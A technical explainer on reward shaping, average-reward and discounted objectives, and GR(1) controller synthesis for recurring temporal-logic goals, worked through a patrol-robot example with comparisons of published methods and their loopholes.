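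Value iteration starts with all three values at 0 and updates them in turn. On the first sweep v(wait-A) becomes 1, on the second v(wait-C) becomes 0.9, and on the third v(wait-B) becomes 0.81, which raises v(wait-A) to 1.729. The values converge to v(wait-A) = 1/(1 − 0.9³) ≈ 3.69, v(wait-C) ≈ 3.32 and v(wait-B) ≈ 2.99. Their algorithm stops when a sweep changes nothing. On a cycle, the exact values approach the limit but never reach it, so a program needs a tolerance or must rely on rounding to stop.

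These values are much higher than the robot's true return of 0.595 because they are calculated as if every step reached a subgoal. The proof still holds, since it works for any potential.

### The sign of the potential

Toro Icarte and colleagues set the potential to Φ(u) = −v(u), while Parac and Ardon build theirs from the positive value. The table gives the shaping terms for both signs, using the values above and γ = 0.9.

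| Step of the machine | Lap reward | Extra with Φ = −v | Extra with Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays in wait-B | 0 | 0.299 | −0.299 |
| wait-B to wait-C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stays in wait-C | 0 | 0.332 | −0.332 |
| wait-C to wait-A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stays in wait-A | 0 | 0.369 | −0.369 |
| wait-A to wait-B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With the negated potential, the robot receives a reward for every step on which nothing happens, and the reward grows as it gets further round the lap. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent fetching coffee receives 0.09 per step before it has the coffee and 0.1 afterwards. Because of discounting, these rewards don't change which behaviour is better. The shuttling robot's return rises from 0 to 2.99 and the patrol's from 0.595 to 3.58, so the patrol keeps its lead of 0.595.

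With the positive potential, the robot loses reward by waiting, and the most it can receive on any step is 0. Parac and Ardon use a smaller discount factor for machine transitions than for the robot's steps, since one transition usually takes many steps. They also apply this smaller factor to the reward itself. If it is 0.9, v(u) is the largest value of 0.9(r + v(u′)), and the three potentials become 2.69, 2.99 and 3.32. If the discount factor for steps is 0.99, the robot now receives a clear signal at each subgoal, since it earns an extra 0.27 for reaching B and 0.30 for reaching C but loses about 0.03 for each step of waiting.

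A potential over machine states still gives no information about where the next subgoal is. It changes only when the machine changes state, so all 39 steps between leaving B and arriving next to C on the long ring earn the same reward. Parac and Ardon use a vision-language model to estimate from images how close the agent is to triggering the next transition, then interpolate between the potentials of the current and next machine states.

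Results with these potentials have been mixed. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared learners with and without shaping in an office gridworld, where the four tasks included a patrol of four locations. Over 60 trials, shaping improved ordinary Q-learning and a variant that reuses each experience for every machine state, but made a hierarchical method worse. In the world of moving coloured balls, where the agent had to learn all ten tasks, every method did worse with shaping. The proof that shaping preserves the best policy does not cover how quickly a learner will find it.

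### When an episode stops mid-lap

The leftover term γᵀΦ(u_T) vanishes only if the run continues forever. Suppose training episodes last 15 steps and the program treats the last step as the end of the task. The clockwise robot completes a lap at step 10 and reaches C at step 15, which leaves the machine in wait-A. With the negated potential, its leftover term is −0.9¹⁵ × 3.69 ≈ −0.76. A robot that completes the same lap and then shuttles between A and cell 9 ends in wait-B, with a leftover term of −0.62. Both earn the same lap reward, so the second robot's return is 0.14 higher, and training with this shaping favors not starting another lap.

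If the task really ends at step 15, the designer can set the potential to 0 there, and the sum is again −Φ(u₀) for every policy. If the cutoff only interrupts the task, the program should again keep its estimate of the later rewards. In the shaped problem, this estimate is the true value minus Φ(u_T), which cancels the leftover term.

Setting the potential to 0 at terminal states can reward failure. Suppose the strict machine moves to a terminal failure state when the robot goes to B and then back to A. With the negated potential, the robot earns 0 − (−3.32) = 3.32 for that mistake, ten times as much as for a step of waiting. Over the whole run it gets only 0.9 × 3.32 ≈ 2.99, against 3.58 for the patrol, so patrolling is still optimal. But a learner that has never completed a lap sees a large reward for failing. Toro Icarte and colleagues note the same effect in their office environment,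 where the agent earns 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. The theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential, so they cannot give bad endings a lower potential than good ones.

### Discounted terms and average reward

Adding γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the agent discounts its rewards by the same γ. Over a long run, Φ(u′) and Φ(u) have the same average, since their sums differ only in the first and last terms. The shaping terms therefore average −(1 − γ) times the mean potential, which depends on the share of time the machine spends in each state.

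On the ring of 100 cells, each lap takes 100 steps. With the negated potential and γ = 0.9, the machine spends 10 steps per lap in wait-B, 40 in wait-C and 50 in wait-A, and the extra rewards average 0.347 per step. The lap reward adds 0.01, for a total of 0.357. A robot that visits B and C once and then shuttles near C forever leaves the machine in wait-A and earns 0.369 per step, so the robot should stop patrolling. With laps of 10 steps, patrolling would average 0.447, well above the 0.369 from shuttling, so a designer who tested only on the small corridor would miss the fault. The fault appears once laps take about 46 steps or more.

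With the positive potential, patrolling does worse than never going to B at even shorter lap lengths, starting at 21 steps. On the long ring, the patrol averages −0.337 per step, while a robot that never goes to B stays in wait-B and averages −0.299.

The remedy is to drop the discount factor from the shaping term and use Φ(u′) − Φ(u), so that the robot earns no shaping reward for waiting. Over T steps these terms add up to Φ(u_T) − Φ(u₀), which is bounded, so their average tends to 0 under every policy. With the same positive values as before, the robot earns 0.332 at B, 0.369 at C and 1 − 0.701 = 0.299 at A, for a total of 1 per lap, the same as the original reward.

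Potentials of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 would split the lap into equal thirds. On the lenient machine, this is the same as giving a reward of 1/3 for each due subgoal, which explains why that scheme ranked policies correctly by their averages. On the strict machine, the same potentials also deduct what the robot has earned whenever it cancels a lap. A robot that shuttles between A and B then alternately gains and loses 1/3, so its average reward is 0.

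The sign of the potential matters more without discounting. The negated potential would penalize the robot 0.332 for reaching B and 0.369 for reaching C, then give it 1.701 at A. The rewards would still total 1 per lap, but the reward would arrive even later in the lap than it would without shaping.

### Shaping for continuing tasks

In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (2020), Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues proved a result of this kind for agents that maximise average reward. As far as they knew, earlier theory covered only discounted and episodic tasks. Their potential Φ(s, a) depends on the action as well as the state, and the shaping term is Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the best next action. The agent learns shaped action values, adds Φ back to them, and picks the action with the highest sum. This recovers the best policy for the original task.

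One method derives the potential from a temporal-logic formula that serves as advice. A cleaning robot, for example, might get the advice "always keep the human visible", because people tend to leave rubbish. An algorithm finds all state-action pairs from which the robot can guarantee that it never violates the formula. These pairs form a safe region and get a potential of 1. Other pairs get a lower potential, which falls with distance from that region. The robot can still ignore the advice if the original reward makes that worthwhile.

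Jiang and colleagues compared this shaping method with plain average-reward learning and with shielding, which blocks any action that goes against the advice. In one experiment, the advice was to stay in the kitchen. When all the dirt was in the kitchen, shielding did well from the start, shaping soon caught up, and both learned much faster than the plain method. When part of the corridor also needed cleaning, the shielded robot never discovered it. The shaped robot learned to clean both areas and outperformed the plain method early in training. The learning curves are averaged over 100 runs. Results were similar for a cart balancing a pole, where the correct advice was to keep the cart within 2.4 units of the centre and the inaccurate advice was to keep it within 2 units. They were also similar in a 6 × 6 gridworld, where the advice was to move only down or right, which a wall made misleading.

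All three tasks continue forever, but their formulas have the form G p, not GF p. The original reward covers the recurring part of each task, and the formula only guides the agent in earning that reward. With the formula GF A, the method would give no guidance on the patrol corridor. The robot can still visit A infinitely often after any move from any cell, so every pair would count as safe and have the same potential, and every shaping term would be 0. A measure of progress towards the next visit has to come from somewhere else, such as the state of a machine that tracks the lap or the distance to the next subgoal.

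## GR(1) specifications: persistent goals that depend on the environment

Suppose C now has a door that other people open and shut, and the robot can enter C only when the door is open. If the door stays shut from some step onwards, no robot can visit C infinitely often, so no controller can guarantee GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C. Wiltsche (2018), in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications*, makes a similar point about robots that must visit every location in a search area repeatedly, which is impossible unless every location is reachable from every other. Wiltsche assumes that the map is known and never changes, but a door changes the map while the robot is working. The designer can instead make the goal conditional on the door:

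GF open → (GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C).

If the door is open infinitely often, the robot must visit all three locations infinitely often. If the door eventually stays shut, the formula is true whatever the robot does. The formula is therefore not in the recurrence class, because on runs that never visit C it is equivalent to FG ¬open.

### The form of a specification

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, call such formulas generalized reactivity formulas of rank 1, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification divides the variables between two players. The environment controls the inputs, here the Boolean variable "open", and the system controls the outputs, here the robot's cell, "pos". Each player has an initial condition θ, a set of step-by-step safety rules ρ, and a list of conditions that must recur. With e for the environment and s for the system, the whole specification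 is

(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF e₁ ∧ … ∧ GF eₘ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ).

The left side lists the assumptions, and the right side lists the guarantees. Here is the full door example, where a prime marks a variable's value at the next step. The robot may now wait where it is.

| Part | Door (environment) | Robot (system) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | none | pos = 0 |
| Safety rules | none, so the door may open or shut at any step | pos′ is pos or a neighbouring cell; if pos ≠ 5 and pos′ = 5, then open′ |
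| Recurring conditions | GF open | GF (pos = 1), GF (pos = 5), GF (pos = 0) |

The conditions inside GF must be plain Boolean combinations of variables, but they can still express requests. Bloem and colleagues specify a lift in which a call button at floor j stays on until the lift arrives. The goal GF (button j → lift at floor j) then requires the lift to answer every call, because an unanswered call would leave the button on and the condition false from then on.

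Writing an assumption that is strong enough can be harder. If the robot had to move at every step, as in the original corridor, GF open would be too weak. The door could shut whenever the robot was next to C and open whenever it was not. Because the robot could not wait beside the door, the door would still open infinitely often, but the robot would never get in. It would be enough to assume that the door is open for two steps in a row infinitely often, because a robot alternating between cells 3 and 4 is in cell 4 at the start of one of those steps. To write this in GR(1), the designer adds a variable that records whether the door was open at the previous step.

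### Synthesis as a game

Synthesis means automatically building a controller from the specification. Bloem and colleagues treat it as a game between the environment and the system. At each step, the environment picks the next inputs from those its safety rules allow. The system sees this choice and picks the next outputs, also within its rules. A player with no legal move loses. If the game goes on forever, the system wins if all its recurring goals are met or if at least one of the recurring assumptions fails.

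A state is winning if the system has a strategy that wins from there against every possible environment. The specification is realizable if the system can start in a winning state whatever initial inputs the environment picks. Otherwise the environment has a strategy that prevents the system from winning, such as shutting the door whenever the robot approaches.

The algorithm for finding the winning states uses one basic operation, Pre. For a set S of states, Pre(S) is the set of states from which the system can force the next state to be in S, meaning that for every legal input there is a legal output that leads into S. In the door example, cell 4 is in Pre(C or cell 4), because the robot can enter C if the door opens and stay in cell 4 if it doesn't.

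### The nested fixed point

The algorithm computes one set Zⱼ for each goal gⱼ. These are the largest sets that satisfy

Zⱼ = μY ⋃ᵢ νW [ (gⱼ ∩ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬eᵢ ∩ Pre(W)) ],

where Zₙ₊₁ means Z₁. The symbol μ stands for a least fixed point, which the algorithm finds by starting with the empty set and adding states until nothing changes. The symbol ν stands for a greatest fixed point, which it finds by starting with a large set and removing states. In words:

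1. Assume at first that every state is winning, so each Zⱼ contains all states.
2. For goal j, start with an empty set Y and enlarge it in rounds. A state joins if the goal is true there and the system can move on to a state in Zⱼ₊₁, or if the system can force a move into the previous round's Y.
3. In the same round, also add states where the system can wait. These are states where some assumption eᵢ is false, and where the system can keep it false until one of the two options in step 2 becomes available. The wait may last forever, because then GF eᵢ fails and the system wins.
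4. When Y stops growing, it becomes the new Zⱼ. Repeat for all goals until no Zⱼ changes.

The next table gives the round in which each state joins Y when the goal is C.

| Robot's cell | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (C) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 or 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 or 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 6 |

Cell 4 with the door shut joins in round 1 because the robot can wait there. Cell 4 with the door open doesn't qualify by waiting, because the assumption is currently true. It joins in round 2 because the next step leads either into C or to cell 4 with the door shut. All 20 states eventually join, and the same happens for A and B, so the specification is realizable.

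The outermost loop matters when the robot can reach a goal in a way that makes the next one unreachable. In the earlier example, a chute drops the robot into a closet at A with no exit. On the first pass, the closet counts as a successful visit to A. But the robot cannot get from the closet to B, so the algorithm leaves the closet out of the new set for B and, on the next pass, removes it from the set for A as well.

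### What the computation costs

Bloem and colleagues bound the work at O(nm|Σ|²) Pre operations, where m is the number of assumptions, n is the number of goals and Σ is the set of states. A direct implementation of the three nested loops takes a number of Pre operations cubic in |Σ|. They reach the quadratic bound by restarting each inner loop from earlier results instead of from scratch. For the door patrol, nm|Σ|² is 3 × 1 × 20² = 1,200. An algorithm that handles states one at a time needs O(nm|Σ||T|) time, where |T| is the number of transitions.

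These bounds are polynomial in the number of states, but every extra Boolean variable doubles that number and so quadruples the quadratic bound. The computation required therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables. For general LTL, it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The classical method translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and then makes the automaton deterministic, and each step can increase the size exponentially. For scale, 2 to the power 2ᵏ exceeds four billion at k = 5. No method can avoid this growth in the worst case, because the problem is complete for doubly exponential time.

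GR(1) gains its efficiency by allowing only one implication. Suppose B has a door too. The designer may want the robot to keep visiting B if B's door keeps opening and, separately, to keep visiting C if C's door keeps opening. GR(1) does not cover such conjunctions of implications in general. If both assumptions are on the left of a single implication, the robot no longer has to keep visiting either B or C when B's door fails permanently.

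### The controller's goal counter

The rounds in the table also tell the controller where to go. It stores the index j of its current goal and has three types of move:

- If goal j is true, it moves to any winning state and advances the index to j + 1, or from n back to 1.
- Otherwise, it moves to a state from an earlier round if it can.
- If some assumption is false, it may also wait among the states that kept that assumption false in the computation.

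The index is the same counter that the lenient reward machine uses to decide when to give a reward. Here, the controller uses it to choose a direction. With 3 index values and 20 game states, the controller has at most 60 states.

When a step changes only the counter, Bloem and colleagues can remove it and go straight to the next index. This often gives the controller fewer states, but it enlarges the compressed data structure their program uses to store the controller, so they remove these steps only when the number of states matters more.

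### Winning by keeping the door shut

An implication is true when its left side is false, so the system can also win by making an assumption fail. Suppose the door has a safety sensor in cell 4, and the designer adds a rule to the environment's safety rules that the door must be shut at the next step whenever the robot stands there. A robot that stays in cell 4 keeps the door shut forever. GF open is then false, so the specification holds even though the robot never visits C.

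The standard algorithm produces this behaviour. The sensor doesn't change the table of rounds. Cell 4 with the door shut still joins in round 1, although the robot can no longer enter C from there. From B, the round numbers decrease along the clockwise route, so the controller goes to cell 4. Once the door is shut, the construction only allows the robot to stay. The robot could have entered C from cell 6, which has no sensor, but the algorithm ranks both cells equally as places to wait.

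Assumptions about other robots can cause a similar problem. Wiltsche notes that if each robot must follow a communication protocol only when its partner does, a naive formula allows both to do anything afterward if neither follows the protocol at the start.

### Repairs and their costs

Bloem and colleagues close part of the loophole by requiring *strict* realizability. The system must then satisfy

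(θᵉ → θˢ) ∧ (θᵉ → G((H ρᵉ) → ρˢ)) ∧ ((θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF e₁ ∧ … ∧ GF eₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)),

where H ρᵉ means that the environment has obeyed its safety rules at every step so far. The middle part forbids the system to break its own rules first. In their example, the environment must keep x true and make x equal to y infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x and make y false infinitely often. Under the plain implication, the system can win by always setting y to the opposite of x, which breaks its own rule but also makes the environment's goal impossible. Under the strict version the specification is unrealizable, which alerts the designer to the conflict.

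The strict version takes no extra computation, because the game described above already enforces it. The plain implication, however, needs two extra Boolean variables to record whether each side has broken a rule. The strict version still doesn't solve the problem with the sensor in cell 4, because a robot that waits there breaks no rule.

The designer can fix that case by changing the assumption to GF (open ∨ pos = 4). Parking in cell 4 now makes the assumption true, so the robot has to reach C, and it must do so from cell 6. This keeps the specification in GR(1) and adds no variables, but the designer has to foresee every way the robot could block the door.

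Missing safety rules are just as hard to foresee. When Maoz and Ringert ran a synthesised controller on their Lego forklift, it tried to lift cargo while already carrying some, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. They then added a rule against this. Their Spectra tools also help engineers find specifications that are not "well-separated", meaning that the system can force the environment to violate the assumptions made about it.

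A more general repair changes the algorithm, not the specification. *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) requires the system's strategy to always leave the environment able to fulfil its recurring assumptions, which rules out parking in cell 4. The algorithm nests four fixed points instead of three, but its asymptotic complexity is the same.

### Shields that repair their assumptions

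A learning agent can use the winning states without following the synthesised controller. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that replaces an agent's proposed action if that action would break a safety rule or lead out of the winning states. Otherwise, the agent is free to pursue its reward.

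Such a shield keeps the recurring goals achievable but doesn't make the agent achieve them, as Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge. On the door patrol, every state is winning, so the shield would let the robot shuttle between A and B forever. It would stop the robot from taking the chute into the closet. The reward still has to give the robot a reason to complete laps.

The shield is reliable only while the environment's assumptions hold, so a monitor checks the safety assumptions at every step. When one fails, the program pauses the agent and does the following:

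1. A logic-based learner weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees.
3. If it can't, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment would defeat the system, and the learner uses it to weaken the guarantees.
4. The tool builds a new shield from the result.

The first test was a mine pump that must run after high water and stay off after methane. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When both occur, the program drops the assumption and requires pumping only when there is high water without methane.

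They also specified a recurring goal, that the pump always eventually clears high water. The synthesis tool found this unrealizable because methane might never go away. Clearing the water takes two consecutive steps of pumping, so they added the assumption that methane is always eventually absent for two consecutive steps, GF (¬methane ∧ X ¬methane), much like the door that stays open for two steps. The monitor cannot detect a violation in finite time. It can only warn that methane has not been absent for two consecutive steps in a long while.

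Georgescu and colleagues trained the agents for 200,000 steps in a mine where the original assumption held, then tested them in one where it could fail. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Rewards are averages, and higher (less negative) is better.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Runs that kept the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
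| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with a fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. During testing, oxygen fell twice as fast once it had dropped to 48 units. The agent with the adaptive shield never ran out and scored 58.8 on average. An agent whose shield used the correct rules from the start scored 75.6, but the difference could be due to chance, since each had five training runs and the standard errors were 20 and 14. A shield that kept the original oxygen rule failed in every run.

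Both tests measure only whether the safety rules hold, so they show that the program can restore safety after an assumption fails, but not that agents keep achieving recurring goals. In one published Seaquest repair, the program deleted two of the recurring rescue goals because the submarine could no longer guarantee them. An engineer who relies on such a shield needs to read the repair log, because the agent may be safe but no longer required to do part of its task.

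### Learning the formula from traces

When nobody has written a GR(1) formula, GR1MINE searches for one using examples of good and bad behaviour (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026, *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*). Each example is a "lasso", a finite beginning followed by a block that repeats forever. This makes GF p easy to check, because it holds exactly when p is true somewhere in the repeating block.

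The formula must be true of every good example. For every bad example, all the assumptions must hold and at least one guarantee must fail. Suppose that in some good patrol examples the door opens regularly and the robot completes full laps, while in another the door never opens and the robot waits outside. In the only bad example, the door keeps opening but the robot shuttles between A and B. The formula GF open → GF C separates the good examples from the bad one. GR1MINE would not need to add GF A, because the robot keeps visiting A in the bad example.

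The program fixes the positions of the temporal operators and searches only for the Boolean conditions inside them. It tries short conditions first, and for each length it varies the number of assumptions and goals. A SAT solver, which looks for values that make a Boolean formula true, checks each combination and reuses information from earlier failures.

Kouteili and colleagues tested it on 120 specifications, with 20 good and 20 bad examples each and a three-minute limit. They compared it with ATLAS, which they ran once with general LTL and once with a simple GR(1) template.

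| Tool | Solved, GR(1) originals (of 60) | Solved, other originals (of 60) | Realizable formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1MINE | 60 | 38 | 98 of 98 |
| ATLAS, general LTL | 33 | 18 | 39 of 51 |
| ATLAS, GR(1) template | 22 | 1 | 23 of 23 |

The unrealizable formulas from ATLAS required the system to control an input, such as making another device send a request. GR1MINE avoids this by allowing only inputs in recurring assumptions and only outputs in recurring goals. This restriction also excludes the lift's goal and the repaired door assumption GF (open ∨ pos = 4). According to the paper's abstract, the speed-up on the GR(1) originals is more than 30 times, but the total running times on them differ by factors of 11 and 14, although these totals count every timeout as only three minutes.

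A realizable formula that separates 40 examples may still differ from the intended specification. The examples were only six steps long, too short for one lap of the patrol. A real robot's log is finite, so someone has to decide which part of it would have repeated forever.

### Every environment, or probability 1

A winning strategy in the game succeeds on every run that meets the assumptions, however the environment times its moves, whereas a probabilistic guarantee concerns the share of runs that succeed. The robot that must move at every step cannot guarantee a visit to C if the door shuts whenever the robot comes near. But if the door is open with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of the robot, a robot that alternates between cells 3 and 4 gets in with probability 1. GF open also holds with probability 1, so it doesn't need to be assumed.

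An interval Markov decision process lies between these two models. It gives each transition a range of probabilities, and an opponent called "nature" picks values within the range at every step. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) look for the policy with the best worst-case probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula.

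It matters whether the ranges include zero. If the door opens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, nature can delay the robot but not stop it. The chance that the door stays shut for 50 steps is at most 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. If the range is 0 to 0.3, nature can choose 0 whenever the robot is next to C, so the door can block the robot forever, as in the adversarial case. Bahmani and colleagues call a model *stable* if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, the exact probabilities don't affect which states can succeed with probability 1, so ordinary MDP methods can find those states. Other models require methods for solving games.

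Bahmani and colleagues point out that models learned from an agent's experience are naturally stable, because they assign a positive probability to every transition the agent has observed. But such a model doesn't cover transitions the agent has never seen, so a robot that has never encountered a jammed door would learn a model in which doors don't jam.

They tested four GR(1) goals on stable models of a drone, with 787 to 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million transitions. One of the goals was

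GF ¬deadlock → (GF reach ∧ GF init),

which asks the drone to keep returning to its target and its starting region unless it ends up in deadlock forever. Their programs handled these models, but the goals have the same loophole as the door patrol. A run that stays in deadlock forever satisfies this formula, so a high worst-case probability doesn't by itself show that the drone is doing its job.

When the model includes probabilities for the environment, the designer can often drop the implication and specify only the goals. For the door with a probability range of 0.1 to 0.3, the designer would maximise the worst-case probability of GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C. A robot that parks in cell 4 then succeeds with probability 0, while one that waits in cell 6 succeeds with probability 1. A reward for each completed lap also removes the loophole, because a robot that keeps the door shut never receives it.

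## Turning recurrence into a number to maximise

A reward for each completed lap produces an endless sequence of rewards, but a learning algorithm needs a single number for each policy so that it can compare them. Discounting supplies one, though most of it comes from the first few laps. In a patrol no lap matters more than any other, which makes the long-run reward per step a natural alternative. Let R_N be the total reward over the first N steps. The limit-average reward of a policy is

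lim inf E[R_N] / N as N → ∞,

where E is the average over chance. The lim inf (limit inferior) is the lowest level to which the averages keep returning. It is needed because the averages may never settle. Suppose the robot patrols for 10 steps, shuttles between A and B for 100, patrols for 1,000, and so on, making each stretch ten times as long as the last. Its average reward then swings forever between about 0.009 and 0.091, and the lim inf is 0.009. Kazemi and colleagues use this definition, while Hahn and colleagues used the upper level in 2018. The choice doesn't affect the best achievable value. In a finite process with bounded rewards, some optimal policy picks its actions from the current state alone, and its average does settle.

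A finite delay does not change the limit average, so a robot that wastes its first million steps and then patrols clockwise still scores 0.1.

### What a positive average implies

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, or for each lap, and 0 otherwise. If a run contains only M of these events, its average reward per step after N steps is at most M/N, which tends to zero as N grows. So a run with a positive long-run average contains infinitely many of them.

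A policy's score is an average over runs, so a positive score implies only that some share of the runs succeed. No run on the ten-cell corridor can earn more than 0.1 per step, so a policy that scores 0.05 must complete infinitely many laps with probability at least 1/2.

The converse fails when the gaps between laps keep growing, as with the doubling lamp. It does hold for a policy with finite memory that satisfies the formula with probability 1 in a finite process:

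1. The environment, the automaton and the policy's memory together have finitely many states. Once the policy is fixed, they form a Markov chain, a process with no choices left.
2. With probability 1, the chain ends up in a closed group of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps visiting every state.
3. Since the formula holds with probability 1, every such group that the chain can reach contains an accepting transition.
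4. Let n be the number of states in the group and p the smallest positive transition probability. From any state, the chance of an accepting transition within the next n steps is at least pⁿ, so the average reward is at least pⁿ/n.

For example, the clockwise robot whose wheels slip on a tenth of all moves averages 0.09 laps per step.

### A fork where the higher average is the wrong choice

A positive average is a sign of recurrence, but a higher average is not a sign of more reliable recurrence. Suppose the robot starts at a fork with two doors:

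- The left door leads to the usual corridor, where a lap takes 10 steps.
- Behind the right door, a trapdoor drops the robot with probability 1/2 into a closet with no exit. Otherwise the robot reaches a small annex, where a lap takes 2 steps.

There is no way back to the fork. The first lap includes the step through the door.

| Choice | Probability of infinitely many laps | Limit-average reward |
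|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The left door is better under the formula GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C, and the right door is better under average reward. The 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues makes the same point by comparing an accepting transition every ten steps for certain with one at every step, but only with probability 0.5. It also gives a small gridworld in which a gamble has a higher average reward than a sure success once the gamble's chance of succeeding exceeds one half.

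Ordinary discounting leads to the same mistake, because it gives the right door a higher value than the left. With γ = 0.9, the left door is worth 0.595 and the right door 2.37. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 9.55 and 24.9.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that reward machines can turn temporal-logic objectives into limit averages with the same optimal policies, which rewards without memory cannot do in general. On the fork, the machine could count steps and reward each lap with the number of steps it took, up to a cap of 10. The left door then earns 10 every 10 steps, an average of 1. The right door has a one-half probability of earning 2 every 2 steps, an expected average of 0.5. Both averages equal the probability of success. The cap is necessary because a reward machine has finitely many states, and it must be high enough for the environment. With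 a cap of 4, the left door averages only 0.4 and again scores below the right door.

### A lottery at the end of each lap

Another approach replaces the average with a quantity that does not depend on speed. Hahn and colleagues add one new state, called the sink, which the agent can never leave. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ (zeta) is between 0 and 1. Otherwise the process continues as before. Only reaching the sink earns a reward, and this reward is 1 and is not discounted, so the value of a policy is its probability of reaching the sink.

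If the robot in the corridor takes the left door and ζ = 0.9, its chance of avoiding the sink for n laps is 0.9ⁿ. This tends to zero as n grows, so the left door has a value of 1. The right door has a value of 0.5, because the robot reaches the sink if it gets into the annex and never does if it falls into the closet. The left door has the higher value for every ζ, however long its laps take.

In effect, the lottery draws a random number of laps, 1/(1 − ζ) on average, and the value is the probability that the robot completes that many. The method can therefore overrate a policy that completes many laps and then stops. Suppose the floor of the corridor gives way after exactly 20 laps. The left door then offers no chance of infinitely many laps, but its value is 1 − ζ²⁰. With ζ = 0.9 this is 0.88, still higher than the right door's 0.5. The right door has the higher value only if ζ is above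 about 0.966. If the floor lasts for 1,000 laps, ζ must exceed 0.9993.

Hahn and colleagues prove that a sufficient threshold always exists. It is enough that

(1 − ζ) × f < d,

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final group of states, over all policies that depend only on the current state of the product. The number d is the gap in success probability between the best such policy and the best of the others. With the 20-lap floor, f = 20 and d = 0.5, so any ζ above 0.975 works. But both numbers depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know when it starts learning.

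If some policy succeeds with probability 1, it ranks first in theory for every ζ, because any policy that can fail is worth less than 1. In practice, the difference may be too small to learn. With ζ = 0.5, a policy that completes twenty laps before a collapse is worth 0.999999. In one experiment, an agent chose between two chains of states. One had many accepting transitions but a bad ending, and the other had none until its good ending. At low ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains equally after 20,000 episodes. As ζ approached 1, the agent switched to the good chain, but its estimate for the bad one did not fall to the true value of 0 until ζ was 0.9999.

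A high ζ also delays the reward. At ζ = 0.99, a robot in the corridor makes 100 laps on average, or 1,000 steps, before it receives any reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition until the run reaches the sink. The expected total is the old value divided by 1 − ζ, so the doors are now worth 100 and 50 and their ranking is unchanged. The paper also shows that the rule Voloshin and colleagues later called eventual discounting, with ζ as the discount factor, gives the same expected total without the sink.

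### Discounting laps more heavily than steps

Leaving most steps undiscounted can mislead Q-learning. Suppose every estimate starts at 1 and the robot shuttles between A and B. Each update replaces an estimate with a mixture of itself and the best estimate at the next state, which is also 1, so none of them ever falls. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to the sink and propose two discount factors:

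- At an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ_B and discounts what follows by γ_B.
- At any other state, it earns 0 and discounts what follows by γ.

Both discount factors are below 1, so Q-learning has a unique solution. As they approach 1, the value of every policy tends to its probability of success, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. This means that γ, the factor for ordinary steps, must approach 1 faster than γ_B, the factor for accepting steps.

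The table shows why, using the fork with γ_B = 0.99 and one accepting state per lap. The third column uses a different corridor, where a lap takes 100 steps.

| γ | Left, 10-step laps | Left, 100-step laps | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.095 | 0.006 | 0.246 |
| 0.999 | 0.525 | 0.088 | 0.454 |
| 0.99999 | 0.991 | 0.910 | 0.499 |

The first row is ordinary discounting because the two factors are equal. Its values for 10-step laps are close to the averages of 0.1 and 0.25. Raising γ to 0.999 is enough for the short corridor but not for the long one. A designer who doesn't know the lap time can't tell which row is safe.

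Bozkurt and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form as the one for the sink. When γ is above some threshold, the optimal policy has the highest possible probability of success. Their proof requires every value to be accurate to within half the smallest difference between two policies' success probabilities. If two routes succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.9001, the values must be accurate to within 0.00005, and the agent can't know this until it has learned about both routes. According to Kazemi and colleagues, Rajeev Alur and others proved in 2022 that no robust translation from general LTL to discounted reward preserves optimal policies.

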